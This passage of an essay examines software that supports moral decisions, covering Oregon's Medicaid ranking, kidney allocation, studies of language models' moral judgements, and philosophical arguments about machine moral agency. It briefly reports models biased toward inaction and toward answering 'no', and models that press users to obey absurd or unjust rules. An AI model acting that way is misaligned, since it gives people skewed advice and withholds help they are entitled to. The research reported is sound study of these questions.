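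Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing any feature its goal leaves out. This prevents the loss in their model, but it is hard to protect features that nobody has identified. The other is to let people revise the goal regularly, so that it always includes the features that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. OPTN's revisions of the lung score are a rough real-world counterpart to this second remedy.

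The lung score, however, only ranks patients who are already waiting, rather than searching every possible state of the world for the one with the most points. This matters a great deal. Suppose officials have already narrowed the health department's choice to three plans, which spend 4, 5 or 6 units on treatment and the rest on prevention. Software that scores only treatment will pick the plan with 6 units. That plan's true value is 4.45, about half a percent less than the best plan's.

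The incomplete list does little harm here because the officials had already rejected plans that neglected prevention. If departments later designed their plans to score well, the shortlist would gradually favour treatment, and ranking would become the kind of optimisation the theorem describes. Even when the average loss is small, one person can lose a lot, such as a patient who misses a transplant because a relevant fact was left out. The theorem is a strong reason not to let software pursue an incomplete goal unsupervised, but a much weaker reason not to use it to rank a few options that people have screened.

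### Oregon's health-care list

In 1990 Oregon tried to rank medical treatments by formula for Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The state wanted to cover more people without paying for every treatment. A commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list it could afford to go but could not change the order.

In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman describe how the commission worked. It had 11 members, including five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and representatives of people who use and pay for health care. Hundreds of specialists estimated what would happen to patients with and without treatment, for thousands of pairs of conditions and treatments. To learn what the public valued, the commission held 12 hearings, arranged about 50 focus groups and surveyed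 1,001 people by telephone.

Respondents rated symptoms and limitations from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The commission had adapted this scale from one that researchers developed in California. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains the Californian scale, on which death is 0 and good health is 1. Someone with a cough who stays in bed all day and cannot work, but can look after herself, scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605. A treatment that restored her to good health for ten years would add 3.95 healthy years.

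The formula was, in outline:

cost per healthy year = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

If curing the cough cost $7,900, each healthy year would cost $2,000. The lower this figure, the higher the treatment's rank.

The commission rejected the result before it reached the legislature. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that surgery for two conditions that can kill, appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), ranked about the same as dental caps for exposed or nearly exposed tooth pulp. DiPrete and Coffman add that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious diseases.

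The formula easily produces this kind of result. Baron and Ubel compare a $100 treatment that adds a hundredth of a healthy year with a $10,000 treatment that adds a whole one. The formula ranks them equally, because the state could give the cheaper treatment to 100 people for the price of giving the other to one.

#### What went wrong

David Hadorn, a doctor who advised the commission, thought the formula left out a morally relevant feature. People feel a duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, even when the same money would produce more total benefit elsewhere. If he was right, Oregon is a clear example of the completeness objection, and better data would not have fixed the list.

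However, designers can sometimes add such a feature once they know about it. Baron and Ubel describe a proposal to ask people directly how many cures are worth as much as a saved life. Someone might rate a condition as halfway between death and good health, which implies that curing 100 people is worth 50 lives. Yet the same person might prefer saving 25 lives to curing those 100 people. Replacing the rating with this answer would place the condition at least three-quarters of the way to good health, so treating it would become a lower priority.

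Other researchers blamed the data and the way the commission applied the method. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list had almost no correlation (−0.08) with these estimates, which were the best available, so it was a poor test of whether cost-effectiveness is the right standard. The correlation was higher for the 1991 list, at 0.39, although the commission had by then stopped ranking by the formula.

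These explanations are compatible. Bad data could explain why a particular treatment received an absurd ranking, but even with perfect data, the formula would rank the $100 and $10,000 treatments equally. Anyone who thinks the $10,000 treatment should rank higher needs a consideration that the formula lacks.

Baron and Ubel suggest that part of the problem lay in how people reacted to the list. In one experiment, 70 people rated 16 treatments, taking cost into account. The researchers ranked the treatments by each person's own ratings, then asked that person whether anything was in the wrong place. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move up treatments with high costs and large benefits. The tendency was weak, but it suggests that people think about cost when they rate treatments one at a time and pay more attention to benefit when they look at a finished list.

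The ratings may also have been distorted. People in an earlier study rated life with a small, almost painless lump on the hand at 92 out of 100, where death was 0. If that rating were accurate, curing 13 such lumps would be worth more than saving a life. When Baron and Ubel began by asking people whether treating a condition did more or less than half as much good as preventing death, people wanted fewer changes to the resulting list. So a ranking may be objectionable because the numbers for the listed features are wrong, even if no feature is missing.

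#### What replaced the formula

The commission started again with 17 broad categories, ranked mainly by what the public had said was important. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within categories, the commission considered each treatment's benefit. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) records that members then moved individual treatments by hand, sometimes far from the rest of their category.

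Federal lawyers then objected to one feature the commission had included, the telephone survey's ratings of life with an impairment. They thought these ratings might reflect prejudice against disabled people, and that using them could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission had to remove the survey results and relied more on its members' judgement. The members denied that the method was biased, but the dispute shows that adding a feature can make the list worse if the feature reflects a prejudice.

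Oregon returned to a formula in 2006, using cost only to break ties. The formula multiplied four numbers: a weight for the treatment's category, the effects of the condition if untreated, the effectiveness of the treatment, and how often patients would need medical care. A treatment for a fatal disease, with a category weight of 40 and scores of 12 for effects, 4 for effectiveness and 1 for need, would get 1,920 points. A perfectly effective remedy for a condition that clears up by itself, with a weight of 5 and scores of 3 for effects, 5 for effectiveness and 1 for need, would get 75. The new formula thus gave more weight to what the old one had missed, but the state's account of the method says the results were still adjusted by hand.

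Oregon has used the ranked list to guide coverage for more than three decades, but the federal government is now ending the arrangement. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that from January 2027 the state may no longer refuse to pay for a treatment because of its position on the list. Oregon must then follow the ordinary Medicaid coverage rules.

The commission discovered the formula's failure by reading the results, without first having a complete list of what mattered. This suggests that users of decision support can catch some errors without such a list. But the commission noticed this error because crooked teeth are obviously less serious than fatal diseases. It would probably not have noticed a missing feature that changed the order of two similar treatments.

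### How people decide kidney cases

People who judge individual patients also work from incomplete lists. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about who should receive a kidney. Researchers asked them to compare pairs of patients and explain their reasoning, which a survey of choices alone would not reveal.

Participants weighted the same features differently and also decided in different ways. Some used shortcuts to simplify the comparison. Participants could change their minds as they talked, and some lacked confidence in their choices because they did not know enough about the patients.

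A weighted sum misses much of this because it uses every listed feature every time. Someone with a shortcut might look at age first and consider nothing else if one patient is much younger. The weighted sum could still predict most of her choices in ordinary cases but go wrong when the age gap is unusually small or large. Designers can use a different kind of model, such as a series of yes-or-no questions, but one kind may not suit everyone.

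Lack of confidence is harder to reproduce in software. When a person says she can't choose without knowing why a patient missed his appointments, she has identified a feature missing from the list. A model trained only on choices would learn which patient she eventually picked, but not that she had wanted to ask about the appointments. Designers could let respondents request more information and use the requests to extend the list. However, 20 interviews with people who had no responsibility for real patients can only suggest which requests are likely.

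### Comparing software with a committee

Hospital committees also leave out relevant features, so it is unreasonable to demand completeness only from software. But this doesn't show that the software is as good as a committee, since one may overlook far more important features than the other.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same cases and let each use the information it would normally have. A separate panel with plenty of time and the full records could then look for facts that each method had missed and decide which of them would have reversed the verdict. Counting every omission would be misleading, because a hundred trivial ones matter less than one that denies a kidney to the patient who should have received it. The panel would overlook things too, so it could show which method missed more, but not everything that either had missed.

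The comparison should also consider who is harmed by omissions. A committee may forget some patients' dependants, but software with no entry for dependants will ignore them in every case, so patients with dependants are disadvantaged each time. This unfairness is more serious, but it is also easier to find in the records and correct, as OPTN did after patients with blood type O fared worse than expected.

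For decision support, the most useful comparison is between a committee that uses the software and one that doesn't. The software's list might remind members of a fact they would have forgotten, but it might also discourage them from looking for anything else. Designers could ask members to write down any unlisted fact that matters before they see the software's ranking. Requests for exceptions to the lung score could also reveal missing facts. If reviewers keep raising patients' scores for a reason that the formula ignores, that reason is a strong candidate for the next version of the list.

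## How current language models handle moral cases

A language model has no list of features for reviewers to extend. If a doctor's description of a kidney patient mentions that she is pregnant, the model can take this into account even if no designer thought of pregnancy. Researchers have to test whether it does, and whether it gives the pregnancy sensible weight.

Tests of language models on moral cases may measure how closely a model agrees with people, how good people think its advice is, whether its answer stays the same when someone rewords the question, or whether it picks out the features of the case that matter. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models on moral questions in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), and argue that researchers have concentrated too much on whether a model reaches the correct verdict,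 when people dispute which verdict is correct.

### Agreement with people

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted the average ratings. Their predictions correlated highly with the real averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to predict better ratings than people gave for good and neutral acts, and worse ratings for bad acts.

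A high correlation only means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three acts at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a model predicts 1, 6 and 9. The correlation is 0.99, yet every prediction is wrong. An agency that used the model to rank complaints about its staff by seriousness would get the order right. But if it dismissed anyone whose conduct scored below 2, it would dismiss the person the model scored at 1, whom the public would have kept with a rating of 3.

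Models can also favor the same outcomes as people, but more rigidly. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on the Moral Machine's car crash cases. Like people, the models broadly favored saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in distinct ways. Takemoto suggests that the models' decisions may be more uncompromising than people's.

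This could matter a lot in public decisions. Suppose 60 percent of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. A model that always chose the younger patient would agree with the majority in every case, but a group of people divided in the same way would sometimes choose the older one.

### How good the advice seems

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people on almost every dimension. But university undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and the test used only ten pairs of answers, as the published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* points out. The reply attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to the style of its language.

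*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated his advice and the model's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, which reported on an early version of the paper, they rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

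The study is good evidence that people like the model's advice, but weaker evidence that the advice is good, because raters can overlook the same things as the model. For example, if neither the model nor the rater considers what a letter-writer owes their sister, the answer will seem complete to the rater.

Public bodies have a particular reason for caution. A welfare office might use a model to decide claims and explain its refusals. If the model always misjudged the claims of people who care for a relative, each of them would get a letter that sounded thoughtful and trustworthy, and some who had good grounds to appeal might not. High ratings from recipients would make the error harder to find.

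### The same case in different words

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that a model's answers to a moral dilemma can depend heavily on details such as whether the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options influenced the answers.

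Other influences of this kind push models' answers in a consistent direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models are biased towards inaction and towards answering "no". The two biases are easy to confuse, because a model that declines to recommend an action usually says no. Asking the question the other way round separates them. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, and the patient using it is less likely to survive than one who is waiting. If asked whether the hospital should move the ventilator to the waiting patient, a model with either bias will tend to say no. If asked whether the hospital should leave it where it is, a model biased towards inaction will tend to say yes, while a model biased towards "no" will still tend to say no.

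| Question | Bias towards "no" | Bias towards inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Should the hospital move the ventilator to the waiting patient? | no | no |
| Should the hospital leave the ventilator where it is? | no | yes |

The first model's answers contradict each other, since together they imply that the hospital should neither move the ventilator nor leave it. The second model's answers are consistent, so a test for contradictions alone would miss its bias. The second model might even be right, because many people think that taking a ventilator away from someone is worse than failing to provide one. A bias towards inaction is an error only if it is stronger than whatever that difference justifies, but this argument can't defend a bias towards a word.

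People are inconsistent too, as the repeated kidney choices showed. But different people waver in different directions, while a public body that uses one model with one standard form would get the same bias in every case. A bias towards "no" would work against all the applicants if the form asks "Should we make an exception for this applicant?" and in their favour if it asks "Should we apply the usual rule?" The public body could put both questions to the model and send the case to an official whenever the answers conflict. This wouldn't catch a bias towards inaction, which would favour whatever policy was already in place.

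### Picking out what matters

*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates the reasoning a model writes before it answers, instead of its verdict. The benchmark draws on 53 experts with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each of 1,000 scenarios, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as mentioning a particular person's interests, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The 23,018 criteria allow for more than one defensible conclusion.

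The researchers tested 14 models on 500 of the scenarios. The table gives the percentage of criteria their reasoning satisfied, for four of the models and on average.

| | Average | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 32.1 |
| Weighing them against each other logically | 47.9 | 65.1 | 51.5 | 43.3 | 26.9 |
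| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 32.3 | 29.4 |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 79.7 |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at finding and weighing the considerations in a case, which is the skill a public body needs more when choosing between two lawful policies. Their omissions could be serious. For example, in a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

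The models' omission of almost half of the relevant considerations is easier to judge when compared with the experts' own work. Some of the experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, and the ones meant to be of high quality earned only a little over half of the maximum score. That score takes the weights into account, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, but it suggests that a capable person writing a page about a hard case also leaves out much of what other experts would include.

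The scores may also partly reflect how much a model writes down. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one, perhaps because small models spell out steps that large ones take without writing them. The developers of some models, including GPT-5, release only summaries of the reasoning. Another language model assigned the scores, and its judgements did not always match those of human experts. Better reasoning did not reliably come with a better final answer. After a correction for length, the correlation between the two was 0.47, which could be due to chance with so few models.

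A model's results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge did not predict its score on *MoReBench* (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). A health department therefore can't assume the model with the best reputation will be best at finding what matters in its cases. It would also have to repeat the test with each new model. Anthropic, for example, has released Claude Opus 5 since the study tested Claude Opus 4.1.

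A smaller set of 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason according to a given moral theory. On average, the models satisfied about 65 percent of the criteria for Kant's theory of duty and for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58 percent for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 percent for David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. This is a problem for systems such as AMULED, which use language models to apply several theories and then combine the results, because they could give virtue ethics its full share of the weight and still represent it badly.

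### Telling reasoning from imitation

Language models learn from text that includes philosophers' discussions of well-known dilemmas, so a model can give an excellent answer to a familiar case by reproducing what others have written. Writing in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), some of them from Google DeepMind, use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without genuine understanding.

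UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper. He distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. The paper proposes several ways to test for competence.

1. Write new cases that the model cannot have seen and that make the expected answer hard to guess. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and leaves a family's relationships badly tangled.
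2. Present each case in different words and formats. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply.
3. Change one feature at a time, including some that matter morally and some that do not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

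To apply the third test to kidney allocation, researchers could describe two patients and then change the day the kidney became available. The recommendation should stay the same. They could then add that one patient's body would almost certainly reject the kidney, and the recommendation should change. A model that passes many such tests on unfamiliar cases is probably responding to the right features. Passing does not show that the model understands those features in any richer sense, and it could still fail on a feature the researchers did not think to vary.

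Somebody also has to decide in advance which features are relevant. That is easy for the day of the week but not for a criminal record, on which the public was divided. Haas and colleagues recognise a broader version of this problem, since moral norms vary between cultures and developers release the same model worldwide. According to UAB Reporter, the researchers think the answer may be an international effort to develop separate tests for different cultures.

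A public body has reason to care how a model reaches its answers, even when the answers are good. According to the paper, competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A model that only imitates does well on cases that resemble those in its training text, so a trial on ordinary cases could make it look safe. But an agency that handles a hundred thousand cases will meet many strange ones, and the model may fail on those.

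May does not believe that any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and closer to some kinds of moral competence than most people believe. He advises sceptics to try the most capable models with reasoning switched on before drawing conclusions. They disagree partly about what competence requires. Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his research has mostly been about the first.

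He also reports that models press users to comply with rules even when the rules are absurd, unjust or illegitimate. He and his colleagues argue that this happens because developers train models to obey the rules that apply to the models themselves, and this training affects the advice they give. If a city used such a model to advise tenants, everyone who asked how to get around an unfair regulation might simply be told to obey it, and the city would then hear fewer complaints about the regulation.

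### An adviser made of several models

If each model overlooks different things, several together might overlook less. Kim and Ahn (2026) built a system on this idea, described in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*. The system follows a procedure of up to 20 steps, based on reflective equilibrium between principles and judgements about cases.

1. The system forms an initial judgement about a dilemma, looks up relevant ethical principles and checks whether they conflict with the judgement. If they don't, it adopts the judgement and skips most of the remaining steps.
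2. If they do conflict, it considers alternatives and scores the reasons for and against each one.
3. If the reasons for one alternative outscore the reasons against it by at least 30 points, the system adopts it. Otherwise it makes further adjustments.
4. It reviews the result for consistency, justification and likely consequences, then presents it as advice for a person to accept or reject.

At five of the steps, one model drafts a response, four others respond independently, and the first combines all the responses. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3. The fullest version of the system can also consult encyclopedias of philosophy and an archive of its past cases.

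Kim and Ahn compared four versions on 20 dilemmas, running each version 500 times. In the simplest, one model carried out the whole procedure. Dividing the work among specialised agents that all used the same model did not improve the advice. Adding the other models did, according to the scores. The fullest version scored 0.21 points higher than the simplest on a five-point scale for justifying its advice, and 0.12 points higher for consistency. It scored lower for following the procedure, but the researchers attribute much of that gap to the scoring, which showed each step of the more complex versions in isolation. The fullest and simplest versions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the measures, although the fullest took nearly four times as long.

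The five models that wrote the advice also produced all these scores. Their scores were close, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. In an earlier study of the procedure, when a single model carried it out, five human experts gave the steps an average of 3.85 out of 5, and the models gave them 4.25.

The experiment shows that such a system can run and leave a record that people can inspect, and that models rate its advice slightly higher when several models take part. Kim and Ahn say it does not show that the advice is morally sound or that it would help anyone decide better. The consistency score does not show how consistent the system would be if the cases were reworded, because the researchers used the same 20 descriptions throughout. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which Lazar would want switched on, and tested no model as recent as Claude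 Opus 5, which they used to help write their analysis code.

Two features of the design could be risky in a public body. The check for conflict comes early, so if the first judgement and the principles the system looks up both leave out the same group of people, the system may stop before the other models produce alternatives. The archive could then spread the error, because it supplies past cases that passed a quality threshold applied by the models themselves. A mistake that passes all five models' checks could become a precedent for the next applicant.

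## Whether moral judgement needs feeling, consciousness or understanding

Some philosophers argue that software cannot make moral judgements because it lacks feeling, consciousness or understanding. They would say this even of a program that passed every test of moral reasoning. Their arguments rest on quite different ideas about what morality demands, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

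### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Véliz argues that a zombie would not be a moral agent. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity, protects vulnerable people and sometimes betrays them, as humans do, but it never feels guilt, empathy or pain.

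1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, which requires caring about something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything.
3. A moral zombie feels nothing.
4. Therefore a moral zombie is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

Véliz thinks an agent must be conscious to work out what should be done. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it moved for that reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks the same is true of algorithms, which already resemble zombies in some of their tasks. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Véliz therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which work out what should be done, and full ethical agents, which are also conscious.

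Véliz also says that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This was easier to accept in 2021 than it is now, when a user can give a language model a reason and see its recommendation change. She could reply that the model has merely received another input, because she thinks that responding to a reason requires feeling its pull.

The zombie example is awkward for anyone who wants to reject moral advice from software, because it gives no reason to expect bad advice. If a wise surgeon had a zombie twin, who behaved identically but had no conscious experience, the twin would recommend the same patient and explain why in the same words. A committee that listened to the twin would make the same decisions as one that listened to the surgeon.

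Véliz has a separate reason to doubt that software will ever fully match human moral behaviour, which is that its instructions only stand in for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination. This worry restates the completeness objection, and researchers can look for such failures in a program's behaviour, whereas no test of behaviour could tell a zombie from a person.

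### Advice from someone who has lived

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, focuses more on what makes moral advice worth taking. He imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. The father is a utilitarian philosopher who always argued for the greatest good of the greatest number but often put his own family first. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would say. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

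Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam's thinking is shallow where it should be deep. Sparrow explains the difference using ideas from the philosopher Raimond Gaita.

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who cannot pass the responsibility to an adviser.
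2. The most valuable advice about such a decision gets its weight from the adviser's life and character as well as from the words.
3. Advisers have this moral authority only if they can stand behind what they say, which requires a life that shows they understand what is at stake.
4. Machines have no such lives, and nobody can make sense of the idea that a machine feels remorse.
5. Therefore machines cannot give moral advice with authority.

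The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has faced the choice and banal on a tea towel.

Sparrow seems right about Adam. But Adam's mistake was to stop thinking, and telephoning the ethicists and obeying them would have been as bad. Sparrow himself holds that no adviser, human or otherwise, can relieve Adam of the decision. So the example counts against deference in general more than against software.

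Public decisions also differ from Adam's. A son may reasonably ask what he in particular owes his father, but an official who allocates kidneys should not let her own life history affect the result. Patients could fairly complain if two officials chose differently with the same file. An allocation rule gets much of its authority from a fair procedure and from reasons that people can inspect. Sparrow could answer that people accept the procedure because they trust those who ran it to have taken the question seriously. In that case, the lung score's authority comes from the committee that chose the weights, and a program that chose its own weights would lack that source of authority.

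He accepts that some moral advice is useful whoever gives it. Explaining how to calculate expected benefit, or what people should notice according to virtue ethics, may help someone see a dilemma differently. A machine can provide this help in the way a book can. This is a modest role, but still a valuable one for a group such as a hospital ethics committee.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons in 2015. One was that moral judgement cannot be written as a set of rules. The other was meant to hold even if the weapons chose their targets as well as human soldiers do.

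1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons.
3. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting one decide, however accurate it is.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the main example from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He obeys the laws of war and takes no pleasure in killing, but he is indifferent to the harm he does, which makes him effective. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that anyone troubled by sending him into battle should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They don't rule out using such weapons, since much better results could outweigh the objection.

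Results seem to matter a lot. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. In 100 attacks, the soldier would wrongly attack 15 more targets than the machine, which would be hard to justify to the victims by citing the quality of his reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either, whereas real soldiers can. Preferring soldiers solely because they can act for the right reasons would make sense only if the soldiers were ideal.

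Dombrovszki objects that the argument would also condemn self-driving cars, which must sometimes make life-and-death decisions. Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged part of the difficulty, writing with Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

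When software supports a decision, the person who makes it has the duty to act for the right reasons. Members of a transplant committee can follow a ranking for the right reasons if they know that a patient comes first because she is likely to die soonest, and they agree that this should count. If they don't know why she comes first, their only reason for following the ranking is that the program put her there, which is not what makes the choice right. So the argument applies only to software that gives verdicts without reasons its users can judge for themselves. Those reasons don't have to describe how the program reached its verdict, although a plausible explanation could hide the program's use of a feature that the committee would have rejected.

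### Whether moral judgement depends on feeling

Sentimentalists hold that morality rests on feeling, while rationalists hold that it rests on reason. David Hume, the best-known sentimentalist, argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and Véliz follows him. Kant and other rationalists argue that people can recognise a duty by reasoning and act on it whatever they feel.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes the rationalists' side on motivation. She points out that most philosophers deny that people act only for their own pleasure, and she notes that people do some things just because they are right. This does not quite answer Hume, because sympathy can move someone who is not seeking pleasure. But she also argues that a desire need not involve any feeling. A teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard may feel nothing about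 it. A machine might want other people to be well off in the same way, without feeling anything.

An adviser only has to work out what should be done, and someone else can supply the motive, so the adviser doesn't need to settle this dispute. A follower of Hume can therefore take advice from something that is never motivated to act.

A greater threat to advisers is some sentimentalists' claim that nobody can fully grasp moral concepts without moral emotions. Semler discusses a comparison by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, in which a blind woman has a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can name the colours of things, but Rodogno thinks she misses part of what colour words mean, such as the connection between certain colours and feeling calm. Semler replies that she still has the concept of red and can learn that people find blue calming. One could add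 that, for practical purposes, she could reliably tell an electrician which wire is red.

Semler treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of this seems to require feeling. Véliz would say that moral understanding requires at least a little feeling, because people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour only if they know what some pain is like.

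In reply, Semler notes that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine being one. The example is weaker than she needs, since those people have all felt pain. She admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. Still, an adviser might be able to rely on other people's experience. Patients have described their pain at length, and a program can use these descriptions to predict which treatment patients would find unbearable, whether or not it understands them.

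### What psychopathy shows

Psychopaths seem to be a natural test of whether moral judgement needs feeling, because they show little guilt or sympathy, though many are intelligent. Véliz thinks they can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions themselves. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which suggests that feeling less may make it harder to care about others.

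The evidence on whether psychopaths can recognise a moral wrong is mixed. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic patients did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking would then be fine. The psychopaths tended to say both would still be wrong, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In a 2012 study, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed that incentive by telling prisoners in advance how many of the acts people considered wrong regardless of the rules. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

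Semler describes several ways to interpret psychopaths' behaviour. They may understand morality but choose to ignore it, or lack the motivation to follow it. Or they may fall short of full moral agency because they govern themselves badly in general, rather than because they lack empathy. She also cites the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, who uses the example of autism to argue that people can deliberate morally without empathy. Other researchers dispute that autistic people lack empathy. They think autistic people share others' feelings but find it harder to tell what those feelings are.

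Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so evidence about them does not settle whether a being with no experiences could make moral judgements. Véliz claims that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient, so a sentient person who lacks moral agency is not a counterexample. If psychopaths do know right from wrong without caring, this would slightly strengthen the case for unfeeling advisers, because it would show that someone can give the right answer without being moved by it.

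The ideal of a dispassionate judge also gives only limited support. Firth's ideal observer is free of passion, and Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that weapons without fear or frustration might behave more ethically than soldiers. Strong feelings can spoil a judgement. But Firth's observer is an otherwise normal person who stays calm while judging, unlike something that has never felt anything, and must be able to picture every fact, presumably including what an illness is like for the patient.

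### Whether software lacks these properties

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the same injury in future. If they are right, a silicon computer with a state that played this whole role would be in pain.

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous objection to the idea that software can understand. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match Chinese questions with suitable Chinese answers. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Functionalists reply that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand. Ned Block imagined the people of China, linked by radio, each doing the job of one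 brain cell. It is hard to believe that the nation would then feel pain, but it is also hard to see why a mass of brain cells should.

Block also distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Information is access conscious if a system can use it for things such as reasoning and memory. An experience is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it. A hospital program could make full use of the fact that a patient is in pain without feeling any pain itself. "Understanding" is ambiguous in a similar way. Researchers can test for understanding in the sense of Semler's abilities, and language models have had mixed results. But tests of what a program can do will not settle whether it understands in the sense of appreciating from experience why pain matters.

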